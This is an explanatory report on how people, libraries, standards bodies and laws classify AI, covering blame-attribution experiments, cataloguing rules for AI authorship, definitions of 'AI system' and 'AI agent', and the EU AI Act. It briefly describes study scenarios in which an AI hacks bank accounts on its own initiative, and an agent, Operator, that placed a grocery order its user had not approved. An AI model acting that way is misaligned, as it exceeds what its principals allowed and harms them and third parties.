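Changing an AI's behaviour has a much clearer effect than changing its description. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about an AI that hacked bank accounts, and varied how much of the plan came from its user. About 160 people rated blame from 0 to 100:

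| What the user told the AI | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| To make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| To make money | 50 | 74 |
| Neither; the AI chose the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

Participants shifted blame to the AI once it chose the method, and they shifted no more when it also chose the goal. They still gave the user who had only asked for money a blame score of 50, so they did not treat blaming the AI as a reason to excuse the user.

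In another experiment, the AI told a human to make money, and the human decided to hack the accounts. Participants gave that human a blame score of 94 but gave an AI that made the same choice 74, so their judgments depended on what kind of thing had acted as well as on what it did. Adding a negligent developer to the story lowered the user's share of the blame but left the AI's largely unchanged. When the developer had skipped safety tests, participants thought the developer had contributed about as much to the loss as the AI had.

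The result also changed when the story split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. Average blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. The comparison is a little rough because the figures come from separate groups of participants and the split version described the hack in more detail. Still, a company might shift blame away from its customers by presenting its product as a chain of separate parts, even without using the word "agent".

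The amount of help also seems to matter more than the kind of helper when people assign credit. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes research by Formosa and colleagues in which people gave a human creator less credit and responsibility the more help the creator had, largely regardless of whether it came from a person or an AI.

### From survey answers to verdicts

All these experiments measure individuals' survey answers, usually given within an hour and with nothing at stake. Random assignment makes them good evidence that a description changed those answers. They do not show that it would change a statute, a regulator's decision or a judgment. Legislators bargain over drafts with lobbyists and lawyers, and judges have to follow precedent and give reasons that a higher court can review. None of the experiments tested people doing those jobs.

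Jurors are easier to imitate in a study, because they are ordinary people who get instructions from a court. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had 199 Americans act as mock jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping that relied on a cloned voice. Each participant judged two cases, dividing fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company deploying the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told participants that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

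In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some of the fault to the AI. When participants could no longer blame the AI, they often shifted its share to the victim or the user instead of the company. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and found it in 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on how they calculated it.

Suppose a juror assigns 40% of the fault to the company, 30% to the AI, 20% to the user and 10% to the victim. If the company absorbs the AI's share, a victim with $100,000 in losses can recover $90,000. If the juror instead divides that share among the other three in proportion to their fault, the victim's fault rises to about 14% and the award falls to about $86,000. In a state that denies compensation to anyone even slightly at fault, this victim gets nothing either way. But a victim whom the juror originally found blameless could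 lose the whole award if the juror shifted any of the AI's share to them.

Of the experiments, this one comes closest to testing a legal classification, because it changed only the AI's status in the case. But all the participants heard the same correction, and no comparison group divided the fault twice without hearing it, so some of the change could have come from participants reconsidering their first answers. They also decided alone, whereas real jurors argue with one another and never see the AI listed on the verdict form.

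Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the whole award from whichever of them can pay. This would help when blame shifts to a user with no money, but not when it shifts to the victim, because the court would still subtract the victim's share of the blame from the award.

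## How do library catalogues classify AI, and does it affect safety?

Cataloguers' treatment of AI is unusually easy to trace because they write their rules down, date them and apply them to every book that arrives. Many books are about AI, and cataloguers give these a subject heading so that readers can find them. Other books contain text or pictures that AI generated, and for these cataloguers have to decide whether the program can be an author.

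### AI as a subject

Most American libraries take their subject headings from a list maintained by the Library of Congress, which includes the heading "Conscious automata". The record for this heading, dated 11 February 1986, gives "artificial consciousness", "synthetic consciousness" and "mechanical brains" as variants that lead a searcher to the official heading. The edhalter library, a personal collection with an online catalogue, has two books under it, a 1964 philosophy volume, *Minds and Machines*, and Pat Cadigan's science fiction novel *Synners*.

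The heading is probably older than its date. The Library of Congress record for "Artificial intelligence" has the same date, which suggests that staff loaded a batch of existing headings into a computer file that day. The two records also share the variants "electronic brains" and "intelligent machines", so the list does not fully separate machines that think from machines that feel. A subject heading reflects what people write about, so it does not commit a library to believing in conscious machines. People wrote about artificial minds long before chatbots existed.

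The Library later added "Generative artificial intelligence" under its general AI heading, and last revised the record in October 2024. Medical libraries use a separate list, MeSH, which added *Generative Artificial Intelligence* in 2025 and includes ChatGPT among its synonyms. In 2023 and 2024, MeSH indexers used the general term "Artificial Intelligence" instead.

Libraries also have genre terms, which describe what a book is instead of what it is about. In May 2024 the Library of Congress approved "Computer-generated literature" for works "generated or manipulated by computer algorithm", and placed the existing term "Computer poetry" under it. A search for "AI generated literature" should lead there too. (The approved list has another variant that begins "Artifical Intelligence", with the spelling mistake.)

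A work's subject is easy to confuse with its genre. In *Robots in the Catalog*, Oliver and Echols ask whether works written by AI are about AI. A cookbook written by a chatbot is about cooking, and an AI subject heading would show it to people looking for computer science. They list "AI art" both as a Library of Congress subject heading for books about such art and as a genre term from a Getty vocabulary for the art itself. A genre term can warn readers that a machine produced a text, but it doesn't identify who is responsible for the text.

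### Who can be an agent

Cataloguing rules use the idea of an agent to deal with responsibility. The *IFLA Library Reference Model* (Riva, Le Bœuf and Žumer, 2017), written for the International Federation of Library Associations (IFLA), defines an agent as something that can act deliberately, hold rights and answer for its actions. This combines the legal and moral senses of the word. Only people and named groups of people qualify, so the Beatles are an agent and Kermit the Frog is not.

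The model also covers software. It classes weather recorders and translation programs, which some people call technological agents, as "tools used and set up by an actual agent". IFLA issued the current text in July 2024, but the latest corrections in it date from December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out.

Under this model, a program could become much better at planning and still be a tool, because Riva and colleagues assume that human beings are ultimately behind everything agents do. A human being can count as an agent without having the three abilities. One of the model's examples of a person, and therefore of an agent, is John I of France, who was king for all five days of his life in November 1316. He did nothing deliberate and nobody could have held him accountable, but he qualifies because he was human. Riva and colleagues require only the potential to form intentional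 relationships with books and other works.

A 2021 Croatian code for libraries, archives and museums is even more explicit. Knežević Cerovski and Pancirov (2025) report in *Umjetna inteligencija (UI) kao agent?* ("Artificial intelligence (AI) as an agent?") that the code excludes from agents anything people create to act for them with some independence, such as computer programs, robots and holograms. This excluded category is close to a computer scientist's definition of an agent.

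Archivists' international model, Records in Contexts, instead defines an agent as an entity that carries out activities in the world. The 2021 version, which Knežević Cerovski and Pancirov discuss, includes *mechanisms* as a type of agent. A mechanism is software or a machine that follows rules set by its designers, builders and users, and that can create or change records. The model's example is Googlebot, the program that Google uses to scan web pages. Knežević Cerovski and Pancirov put ChatGPT and Google Translate in the same category. The equivalent model for museums allows only people and groups to be actors, so a museum would record ChatGPT as something that somebody used.

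These differences make sense given what each profession needs to know. An archivist has to record what produced an automatic log, because that affects how far anyone should trust the log as evidence. A librarian uses the author field mainly to group works by the person or body responsible for them. Calling Googlebot an agent doesn't take responsibility away from Google, because the definition of a mechanism refers to the people who set its rules. Language models fit that definition less well than web crawlers do, because nobody wrote the rules by which they choose their words.

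### Spirits, pets and Racter

Cataloguers dealt with unusual authors for decades before language models arrived. Hovde (2023), in *When is an Author Not an Author?*, describes how American rules of the 1940s handled books that a dead person had supposedly dictated through a medium. The rules treated the medium as the author and put the spirit second, although title pages usually gave the spirit more prominence. In 1978 the second edition of the Anglo-American Cataloguing Rules (AACR2) reversed the order. Cataloguers also began adding "(Spirit)" after the dead person's name to distinguish these books from those the person wrote while alive.

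Hovde explains that the change partly freed cataloguers from judging who really wrote a book, so they could concentrate on describing it.

Libraries could not credit animals as creators until the cataloguing rules changed with Resource Description and Access (RDA), which American libraries adopted in 2013. RDA treated "a real non-human entity" as a kind of person for cataloguing purposes, so a library could credit Millie, the springer spaniel whose 1990 memoir appeared "as dictated to Barbara Bush". Black Beauty has an entry in the Library of Congress's file of authorised names. Nearly all catalogues still give the main credit to Anna Sewell, though her title page presented her only as the translator of the horse's story from the "original Equine".

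In 2020 the editors brought RDA into line with IFLA's model. Cataloguers call the new version official RDA and the earlier one original RDA. Official RDA allows only real people and groups of people to be authors, so a dog credited with writing a memoir can be listed only as a "related entity", a catch-all category that doesn't show what the dog supposedly did.

In 1985 the librarian Meredith Merritt described asking colleagues how to catalogue *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book by a computer program called Racter. The head cataloguer suggested entering it under an organisation, since both the program and its programmers had produced it. The serials librarian had a hunch that Racter was male, and reasoned that "if you can argue for gender, you can probably argue for personhood". A professor of English cited Maimonides to argue that Racter was under thirteen, had not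 had a bar mitzvah and so could not be morally accountable for the book.

The catalogue record used the title as the main entry and listed the programmers as additional names, which avoided the question of authorship. Racter later got its own entry in the Library of Congress file, but as the title of a work. One of the programmers, William Chamberlain, insisted that Racter was the author. But as with the portrait at Christie's, people had done more of the work than the publicity suggested. Chamberlain and his colleague Thomas Etter had written all of Racter's source text and templates, and they seem to have edited its output.

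None of the rulebooks mentions AI. In *Who wrote this??*, Hovde (2024) works out what each would imply for an AI author, and the last column of this table gives her answers.

| Rules | Spirit | Animal | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Library Association, 1941 and 1949 | Second to the medium | Not mentioned | "Sure, why not" |
| Anglo-American rules, 1967 | Optional, after the medium | Not mentioned | Probably not |
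| AACR2, 1978 | Author | No provision | Probably not, but maybe |
| Original RDA, 2013 | Author | Author | Yes |
| Official RDA, 2020 | Probably still an author | "Related entity" only | Absolutely not |

AI became eligible to be catalogued as an author in 2013, through a phrase that suits animals better than software. It lost that eligibility in 2020 because the editors wanted their rules to match an international model. Neither change reflected progress in computing. In March 2021, cataloguers on a professional mailing list discussed a book "authored" by GPT-3, an early language model. Hovde counted 45 messages in a week and found no final agreement.

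### Two American rules

In the United States, the Program for Cooperative Cataloging (PCC), a network of libraries that contribute records under shared standards, makes much of the decision. It released guidance on AI-generated works in February 2024, although UWM's resource guide *Ethical AI and Librarianship* says the document was created in November 2023. The PCC told cataloguers to treat an AI program as software, and therefore as a work in its own right, and to link it to the book as a "related work", even if the book named the program as its author.

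Knežević Cerovski and Pancirov reproduce a sample record for *I Am Code*, a collection of poems by the OpenAI model code-davinci-002. The record lists the three human editors by name and the model as a related work, with a note that the model generated the poetry. A record can also include the company, as in PCC's sample entry for the image generator Dall-E 2, which lists OpenAI as the programmer.

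PCC also considered invented names. If people publish AI-generated text under a pseudonym, cataloguers attribute the pseudonym to those people, not the software. They do the same if people write a book themselves and pretend an AI wrote it.

PCC and the Library of Congress share a separate set of policy statements, which adapt official RDA for American use and seem to support the opposite conclusion. In March 2025, the statement on non-human entities contained only a promise that a policy would follow once staff had evaluated the guidelines (LC-PCC, 2025). By October, the RDA Toolkit, the website that hosts the rules, had an instruction to describe a non-human entity as an agent. The RDA Toolkit statement of July 2026 has the same wording. In August, a further RDA Toolkit statement included a sentence confirming that an agent "may also be" a non-human entity, which was missing from an earlier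 LC-PCC statement.

PCC had announced by January 2022 that it intended to depart from official RDA on non-human authors, as Hovde notes, so the 2026 dates should not be read as a response to more capable AI. American cataloguers also revise these statements constantly. PCC's *Updates from the RDA Implementation Task Group* (2026) counts 316 revisions in the June release alone, many of them about which vocabulary to use. The wording on non-human agents does not mention AI or software.

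A cataloguer could still argue that the wording covers ChatGPT, which is real, is not human and has its name on some title pages. But PCC has a document specifically about AI, which would normally take priority over general guidance. The two apply to different rulebooks, however. Oliver and Echols pointed out in January 2026 that the AI guidance covered original RDA and that official RDA had no equivalent yet.

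The gap has little effect on daily work for now, because PCC (2026) told libraries in April 2026 to keep using original RDA until further notice. That month, *AI Materials in the Library* (Bellizzi, Perryman and Wiegand, 2026) still taught the related-work rule to cataloguers at SHARE, an Illinois library consortium. PCC updated the AI guidance in May. If the update keeps the related-work rule, cataloguers will need to know which instruction takes precedence when they change rulebooks.

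That change is taking a long time. The new rulebook came out in 2020, and PCC set aside three years, until April 2027, for libraries to adopt it. In August 2026, PCC still described its timetable as tentative (PCC, 2026). Much of the delay comes from training and documentation, which supports the claim that categories are hard to change once people have built them into procedures.

The two instructions also conflict less than they seem to, because neither results in a label that shows what the animal or program did. The policy statements recommend the general label "related agent of work" for a non-human entity, where a human writer would be an "author". A dog credited with a memoir would get that label, while ChatGPT gets "related work".

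Hovde agrees that ChatGPT is software but finds the label "related work" unsatisfying. The same label would connect the soundtrack of *Wicked* to the film, even though catalogues can record relationships as exact as "music for radio program work". She suggests a new label, such as "Generated by", or an existing field for notes on methodology. "Generated by ChatGPT" would be more useful to readers than either current option, and librarians could adopt it without agreeing on whether software is an agent.

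### Authorship in copyright

The US Copyright Office is now stricter than librarians about accepting a machine as an author, although it once did so. According to Oliver and Echols, its 1985 registration of *The Policeman's Beard* listed the program Racter as the author and the programmers and the illustrator as the copyright holders. In 1993 it registered *Just This Once*, a novel from a program designed to imitate the writer Jacqueline Susann, and named only the programmer.

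Since March 2023, US Copyright Office (2023) policy has been that an author must be human. Applicants for registration have to disclose AI-generated content and explain what they contributed themselves. If they don't disclose it, they risk losing the registration. This duty is enforceable, but it protects the accuracy of the copyright register, and the seller of a cheap AI-written guide has little reason to register it.

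The Office's 2025 report, which Oliver and Echols quote, leaves decisions to individual cases. AI output can qualify for copyright protection if someone uses AI as a tool and determines the expressive elements of the result. "Tool" here describes how a person used the software on one occasion. The same program could be a tool for a novelist who reworks every page but not for someone who types one line and publishes the result. In the second case, the text may have no author under copyright law, but someone still chose to publish it, and responsibility for any harm it causes is separate from ownership.

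### Would a reader know?

In August 2023, the New York Mycological Society warned that AI-written guides to foraging and identification had flooded Amazon and other shops. It asked people to buy only books by known authors and foragers, because "it can literally mean life or death". A reader could die from eating a poisonous mushroom that a guide described as edible. Oliver and Echols count these guides among what they call "deadly deceptions".

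Catalogue rules place no duty on the company whose model generated a mushroom guide, the person who published it or the shop that sold it. They affect only how librarians describe books that a library has acquired, and many buyers of these guides never consult a library catalogue. Librarians can, however, use the catalogue to warn readers that a guide was written by a machine, so that they can choose another one.

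The related-work rule provides that warning only when the cataloguer knows about the AI. Oliver and Echols stress that deceptive books claim to have human authors. The catalogue is then likely to list an invented mushroom expert like any other writer. PCC's rule on pseudonyms does not expose the deception unless somebody adds a note. IFLA's definition keeps ChatGPT out of the author field of an honestly labelled book because nobody can hold ChatGPT accountable. The same is true of a made-up expert, but cataloguers can rarely check whether an author exists.

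To identify AI-written books, Oliver and Echols suggest checking whether the author has any online presence, publishes several books a year on unrelated topics or has reviews from other human authors. They also list words that AI tends to overuse, such as "delve". SHARE's *Member Comment Requested for the Proposed AI/ Computer-Generated Material Policy* acknowledges that unmarked AI books can be hard to identify. Word lists will become outdated as models change, and they could unfairly flag human authors who use those words. The author's record is better evidence, particularly for a subject like mushrooms, where real experts tend to know one another.

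Libraries also differ in what they do with a book they suspect contains AI content. Oliver and Echols compare three university practices. The first is to return the book to the vendor without cataloguing it. The second is to mention the known or suspected AI content in the summary, which most library search pages display before other notes. The third is to follow PCC's guidance and always add genre terms and a note on how much AI was involved.

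If the librarian's suspicion is right, the forager is safest returning the book. If the forager keeps it, a plain warning in the summary is likely to help more than a related-work entry further down the record. Where the warning appears matters more to this reader than whether the catalogue treats the program as an agent.

Library catalogues sometimes omit AI use that a publisher has disclosed. Knežević Cerovski and Pancirov found a Croatian book about consciousness and matter whose publication details credit AI applications for the cover and illustrations, but the library record omits this credit. The same library did record the illustrators of *Život jednog psa* ("The life of a dog") as "Ante Dujmović and AI", just as they appear in the book.

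Libraries can label their own use of AI more easily. OCLC, which runs the shared catalogue WorldCat, asks for a dated note on any catalogue record that AI created without human review. The note is removed once a cataloguer has checked the record against the book. The person adding the note knows where the record came from, but a librarian rarely knows where a suspicious mushroom guide came from. The guide's publisher does know, so a duty to label it would work better if it fell on the publisher rather than the library.

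## How do standards bodies define AI systems and AI agents?

A law requiring publishers to label AI-written mushroom guides would have to define AI, and legislators often borrow that definition. Sources include the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that agrees on policy recommendations, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write technical standards together. Their definitions are voluntary until laws, contracts or auditors adopt them.

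### Three versions of "AI system"

The OECD agreed on its definition in 2019 and revised it in November 2023. In July 2022, ISO and IEC published *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022), a vocabulary that engineers usually call by its number, 22989.

| | OECD, 2019 | ISO/IEC, 2022 | OECD, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Machine-based system | Engineered system | Machine-based system |
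| Whose goals | "Human-defined objectives" | "Human-defined objectives" | "Explicit or implicit objectives" |
| What it does | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | Generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions | Infers from its input how to generate such outputs |
| Effect | Influences real or virtual environments | Not mentioned | Can influence physical or virtual environments |
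| Independence | Varying autonomy | Varying automation (in a note) | Varying autonomy and adaptiveness |

The terms "engineered system" and "human-defined objectives" suggest a tool, because they imply that people built the system and chose its purpose. "Infers", "autonomy" and "influence" suggest an agent in the technical sense. The OECD's first definition used both kinds of language. Its second added "infers" and dropped "human-defined", the term that referred most clearly to people.

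The OECD made this change because systems that learn can end up with objectives nobody wrote down. Developers may train a language model to imitate text and then to produce answers that human raters like, but they can't list every aim the model picks up during training. Under the 2019 wording, a company could have argued that a program pursuing an unintended goal was not an AI system. A court might well have rejected this, because people had still given the program an objective, but the new wording removes the argument.

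The more agent-like definition therefore covers more software, but it doesn't shift any duties onto the software. In a law that uses it, the definition helps determine whether the law applies, and other clauses specify who has the duties. The ISO/IEC vocabulary similarly describes roles for AI providers, producers, customers, partners, subjects and relevant authorities, but not for the AI agent itself.

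### Agents and autonomy

The three versions differ more than they seem to, because they use "autonomy" in two senses. For the OECD, a system has some autonomy if it can act to some degree without human involvement, which ISO/IEC call automation. ISO/IEC reserve "autonomy" for a system that can change its goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. They call a system that works under those constraints "heteronomous".

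Operator, the program that bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs, had autonomy in the OECD's sense because it placed the order while he was away from his computer. Whether it had autonomy in the ISO/IEC sense is less clear. It may have changed its goal from finding eggs to buying them, or it may have misread its original goal. OpenAI could also switch it off, which looks like outside control. A safety duty on "autonomous AI" would cover nearly every AI product under the OECD definition and very few under the ISO/IEC one.

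ISO/IEC define an AI agent as something automated that perceives its surroundings, reacts to them and acts "to achieve its goals". The word "its" assigns the goals to the agent, whereas the definition of an AI system refers to human-defined objectives. The vocabulary's introduction warns against reading much into such language, explaining that words like "understanding" and "decisions" are not meant to anthropomorphise AI and that some systems can "rudimentarily simulate" these characteristics.

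The definition is also so broad that a thermostat arguably qualifies, since it senses the temperature and turns on the heating to reach a target. A rule for shopping agents would have to add a further condition, such as the power to spend money.

Other organisations have copied the definition anyway. FAME's *Artificial intelligence agent (AI agent)* (2025), an entry in a European glossary for automated transport, repeats it nearly word for word under the heading "Current consensus". A sales listing for the ISO/IEC vocabulary shows identical national editions in Japan, Australia, Brazil, India and several European countries.

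The vocabulary was published four months before ChatGPT, and parts of it are now outdated. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that handles a broad range of tasks with "a satisfactory level of performance". Today's chatbots easily meet that definition, although according to a note in the vocabulary, people often use the term to mean something stronger.

A draft amendment that ISO/IEC (2025) put to a vote in August 2025 would add 17 definitions, including "large language model", "foundation model" and "prompt". It would also describe AI alignment, roughly as the effort to keep the use and outcomes of AI in line with human values and expectations. None of the new definitions is about agents, and the draft keeps the 2022 definitions of "AI agent", "AI system" and "autonomy".

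Even this modest update has been slow. In April 2024, the committee in charge, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, allowed 36 months for it and aimed to publish in October 2026. ISO/IEC have since scheduled publication for March 2027, more than four years after ChatGPT's release. Germany's standards body, DIN, lists a second amendment that began in October 2025 but doesn't give its subject.

### How the OECD's wording became law

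The US Congress copied the 2019 definition almost whole into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, including "human-defined objectives".

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in 2021, it defined AI by combining part of the OECD's wording with a list of techniques used to develop software: machine learning, logic-based methods and certain statistical methods. The list would have needed updating whenever engineers invented a new technique, and the statistical entry could have covered a good deal of ordinary software.

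The OECD was revising its definition of an AI system while the EU's legislators were negotiating. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the OECD expected the EU to adopt the new definition. The EU dropped the list of techniques and used the new OECD wording with small changes. One change is that an AI system "may exhibit" adaptiveness after deployment, so a model that stays fixed after release still counts as an AI system.

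US federal law, which had copied the OECD's definition, kept the phrase "human-defined objectives" after the OECD dropped it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, uses the newer wording about inference and implicit objectives but begins with "an engineered or machine-based system", which combines the ISO/IEC and OECD phrases. The federal law's older wording fits the claim that categories become hard to change once others have copied them. The OECD could revise its text in one decision, but each legislature that had used the old version would need to amend its own law.

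### How a voluntary standard gains legal weight

A borrowed definition affects what a law covers, and standards can also determine what companies do to comply with that law. In the EU this happens through *harmonised standards*, which companies can use to show that a product, service or process complies with EU law. The European Ombudsman explains that a recognised European standards organisation develops these standards at the Commission's request.

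Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gains a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. Using the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't use it must prove compliance some other way, which usually costs more and is less certain to work.

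In May 2023, over a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for it. They gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. The first of these standards referenced in the Official Journal was EN 18286:2026, on quality management for high-risk AI systems. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* ("The European Union publishes the first harmonised standard"), the Commission announced this on 19 October 2026, nearly three and a half years after its request.

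In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. Legislators amended the Act in 2026, and it is now expected to take full effect only in 2028, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). CEN and CENELEC have no power to delay a law, but the Act was hard to apply without their standards.

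A quality management standard such as EN 18286 covers company procedures, such as reviewing designs, keeping records and handling faults. It doesn't limit how often a shopping agent may buy the wrong thing. Following the standard is therefore better evidence of careful procedures than of a safe product, and companies will need other standards for requirements such as accuracy and human oversight.

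Private buyers can require a standard even when no law does. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and companies can pay an outside auditor to certify that they follow it. A hospital or bank can demand the certificate before it signs a contract. Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* ("ISO 42001 now in German") compares ISO/IEC 42001 with EN 18286 as proof of compliance. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may win a company customers, but it does not give the company the presumption of conformity under the AI Act, which only harmonised standards provide.

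### Who writes the standards

Countries formally write international standards through the national standards bodies that belong to ISO and IEC, but individual experts do much of the drafting, and their employers often pay for their time. ANSI, the American member, runs the secretariat of the AI committee. The parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), met in São Paulo in May 2026, and its liaison organisations included the European Commission.

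*Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, examined who these experts were on JTC 21, the European committee. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, cites its finding that 55% of the 143 members represented companies (54) or consultancies (24). Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from US companies.

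These numbers don't measure how much influence each participant had. National bodies, not individual experts, approve European standards. A company's engineers may also know more than anyone else about how its systems fail. Corporate Europe Observatory, which compiled the numbers, campaigns against business influence in Brussels, so it already had a view on the issue. Still, firms that will have to follow a standard have an obvious interest in making it easy to meet, and consultancies can earn money by helping clients with a complicated one.

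Comparing successive drafts to see whose proposals survived would give stronger evidence, but outsiders can't easily do this. In questions to the European Commission, Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the European process had no public minutes or list of participants, and that confidentiality rules bound those who took part. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) defended the process, calling transparency a key principle of standard-setting and pointing to a mandatory code of conduct, which participants hear about at the start of each meeting.

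The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, and proposed transparency rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Ombudsman noted that the EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, but had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

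The secrecy matters more for harmonised standards than for a vocabulary. If JTC 21 accepts a test of human oversight, a company that passes it is presumed to meet the legal requirement for oversight. People harmed by the product may want to know who argued for that test and what the alternatives were.

### An identity for the agent

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance but doesn't regulate companies, has started an initiative on standards for AI agents. One of its early outputs is a concept paper proposing a project on how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do. The paper is not yet a standard.

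According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the NIST project would examine ways to log and audit what agents do. An investigator could trace an action to the "nonhuman identity" that performed it, then to the human who delegated the permission. NIST wants to adapt existing technology for this, including OAuth, which lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password, and OpenID Connect, which lets a service check who has logged in.

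Limited permissions could have prevented Fowler's $31.43 order. He had logged Operator in to his grocery accounts, so the shops probably couldn't distinguish its clicks from his. If Instacart had offered separate permissions for searching and buying, he could have granted only the first. Instacart's servers would then have refused the order, and he would not have had to rely on Operator to ask before spending money. This works only if the agent connects through a channel that enforces the permissions, but Operator used the website through a browser, much as a customer would.

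NIST's approach gives the program its own identity but doesn't hold it responsible for anything. The program is an agent only in the technical sense, and its actions are traced to the person who delegated the permission. In this case that would be Fowler, even though the safeguard that failed was OpenAI's. A log that ends with the user could make the user the easiest party to blame, so a fair record would also need to show which company's software was running and which of its safeguards should have stopped the purchase. The record would also have to work across companies, or it would leave the gap that Luitel found in the case of the unwanted shirt.

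### Did a shared definition help countries cooperate?

If "AI system" works as a boundary object, the bodies that share the definition should apply it differently and still manage to cooperate.

Definitions of "AI system" differ. ISO/IEC and the OECD disagree about autonomy, and the US federal definition still refers to human-defined objectives, while the EU's does not. Standards bodies continue to cooperate, and ISO and CEN have put the draft amendment to the ISO/IEC 22989 vocabulary through parallel votes, even though that vocabulary will keep a definition of "AI system" that differs from the AI Act's.

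It is harder to show that the shared definition made this cooperation possible. ISO and its European counterparts worked together on standards for decades before anyone needed to define AI, and they might have done so here without common wording. The OECD made a slightly different case for a shared definition. In a post that The Living Library republished, it argued that if all governments agreed on the same definition, this would allow "interoperability across jurisdictions". It hoped governments would agree on one meaning, but so far they have mostly adopted similar wording.

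A company that sells the same chatbot in Paris and Los Angeles can probably make one list of its AI systems for both places, because a modern chatbot counts as an AI system under every version of the definition. The differences between versions matter for simpler software, where a company may need legal advice to find out whether a law applies.

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system depends heavily on the word "infers", and in February 2025 the Commission had to issue guidelines on what the definition covers. In them, the Commission acknowledges that no exhaustive list of the systems inside or outside the definition is possible. It also excludes some uses of long-established methods, including linear and logistic regression, while accepting that these methods can infer.

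Logistic regression is a standard way to estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan. Suppose one bank uses it, another uses a neural network, and both wrongly refuse the same customer. The second bank clearly has an AI system, but the first can cite the guidelines to argue that it doesn't. Its regulator would have to win that argument before enforcing any of the Act's duties. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so neither side can be sure of the outcome until a judge decides. A definition meant only to give engineers a common vocabulary could have left the question open.

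## How do AI safety laws sort systems, and where do agents fall?

Under the EU's AI Act, the first question is whether the bank's credit model is an AI system. The Act then sorts systems by purpose and, separately, sorts the large models inside them by capability. A company must answer several more questions, and each "yes" brings different duties.

Most of these duties fall on providers or deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, while a *deployer* uses an AI system in its work. Private users have no duties under the Act, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

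| Question | Main duties if the answer is yes | Who has them | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the Act prohibit the practice? | Do not sell or use the system for it | Providers and deployers | February 2025; two more bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Is the use high-risk? | Manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight, meet accuracy and security requirements | Mostly providers | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
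| Does the system talk to people or generate content? | Tell people they are dealing with AI; mark generated content | Providers, and deployers for deepfakes | August 2026, with some marking duties from December |
| Does it contain a general-purpose model? | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright, summarise the training data | Model providers | August 2025 |
| Does the model pose systemic risk? | Test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Model providers | August 2025; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |

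A system can meet several of these descriptions at once. The high-risk duties are the most extensive of those that apply to systems. The amendments delayed these duties for the listed uses, which would otherwise have started on 2 August 2026. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 27 July 2026 as the day the amendments took effect.

### What makes a use high-risk

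A system can be high-risk only if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device, or if its intended purpose is on a list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. The European Commission calls this list exhaustive in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Only a formal amendment can add a use.

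Some systems with a listed use can still avoid the high-risk category. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) explains the four exceptions, which cover systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a human has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions or prepare for an assessment that a human will properly review. No exception applies if the system profiles people. A provider that relies on an exception must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

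### When a model poses systemic risk

A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The Act treats it as posing *systemic risk* if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, because harm from such a model could spread widely. Since capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication).

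Engineers estimate this number by multiplying a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the tokens (pieces of words) in its training text, and then by six. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This model is over the line. Its provider can argue that it poses no systemic risk anyway, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the line. A model's autonomy and its ability to use tools can be decisive for such a designation, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*

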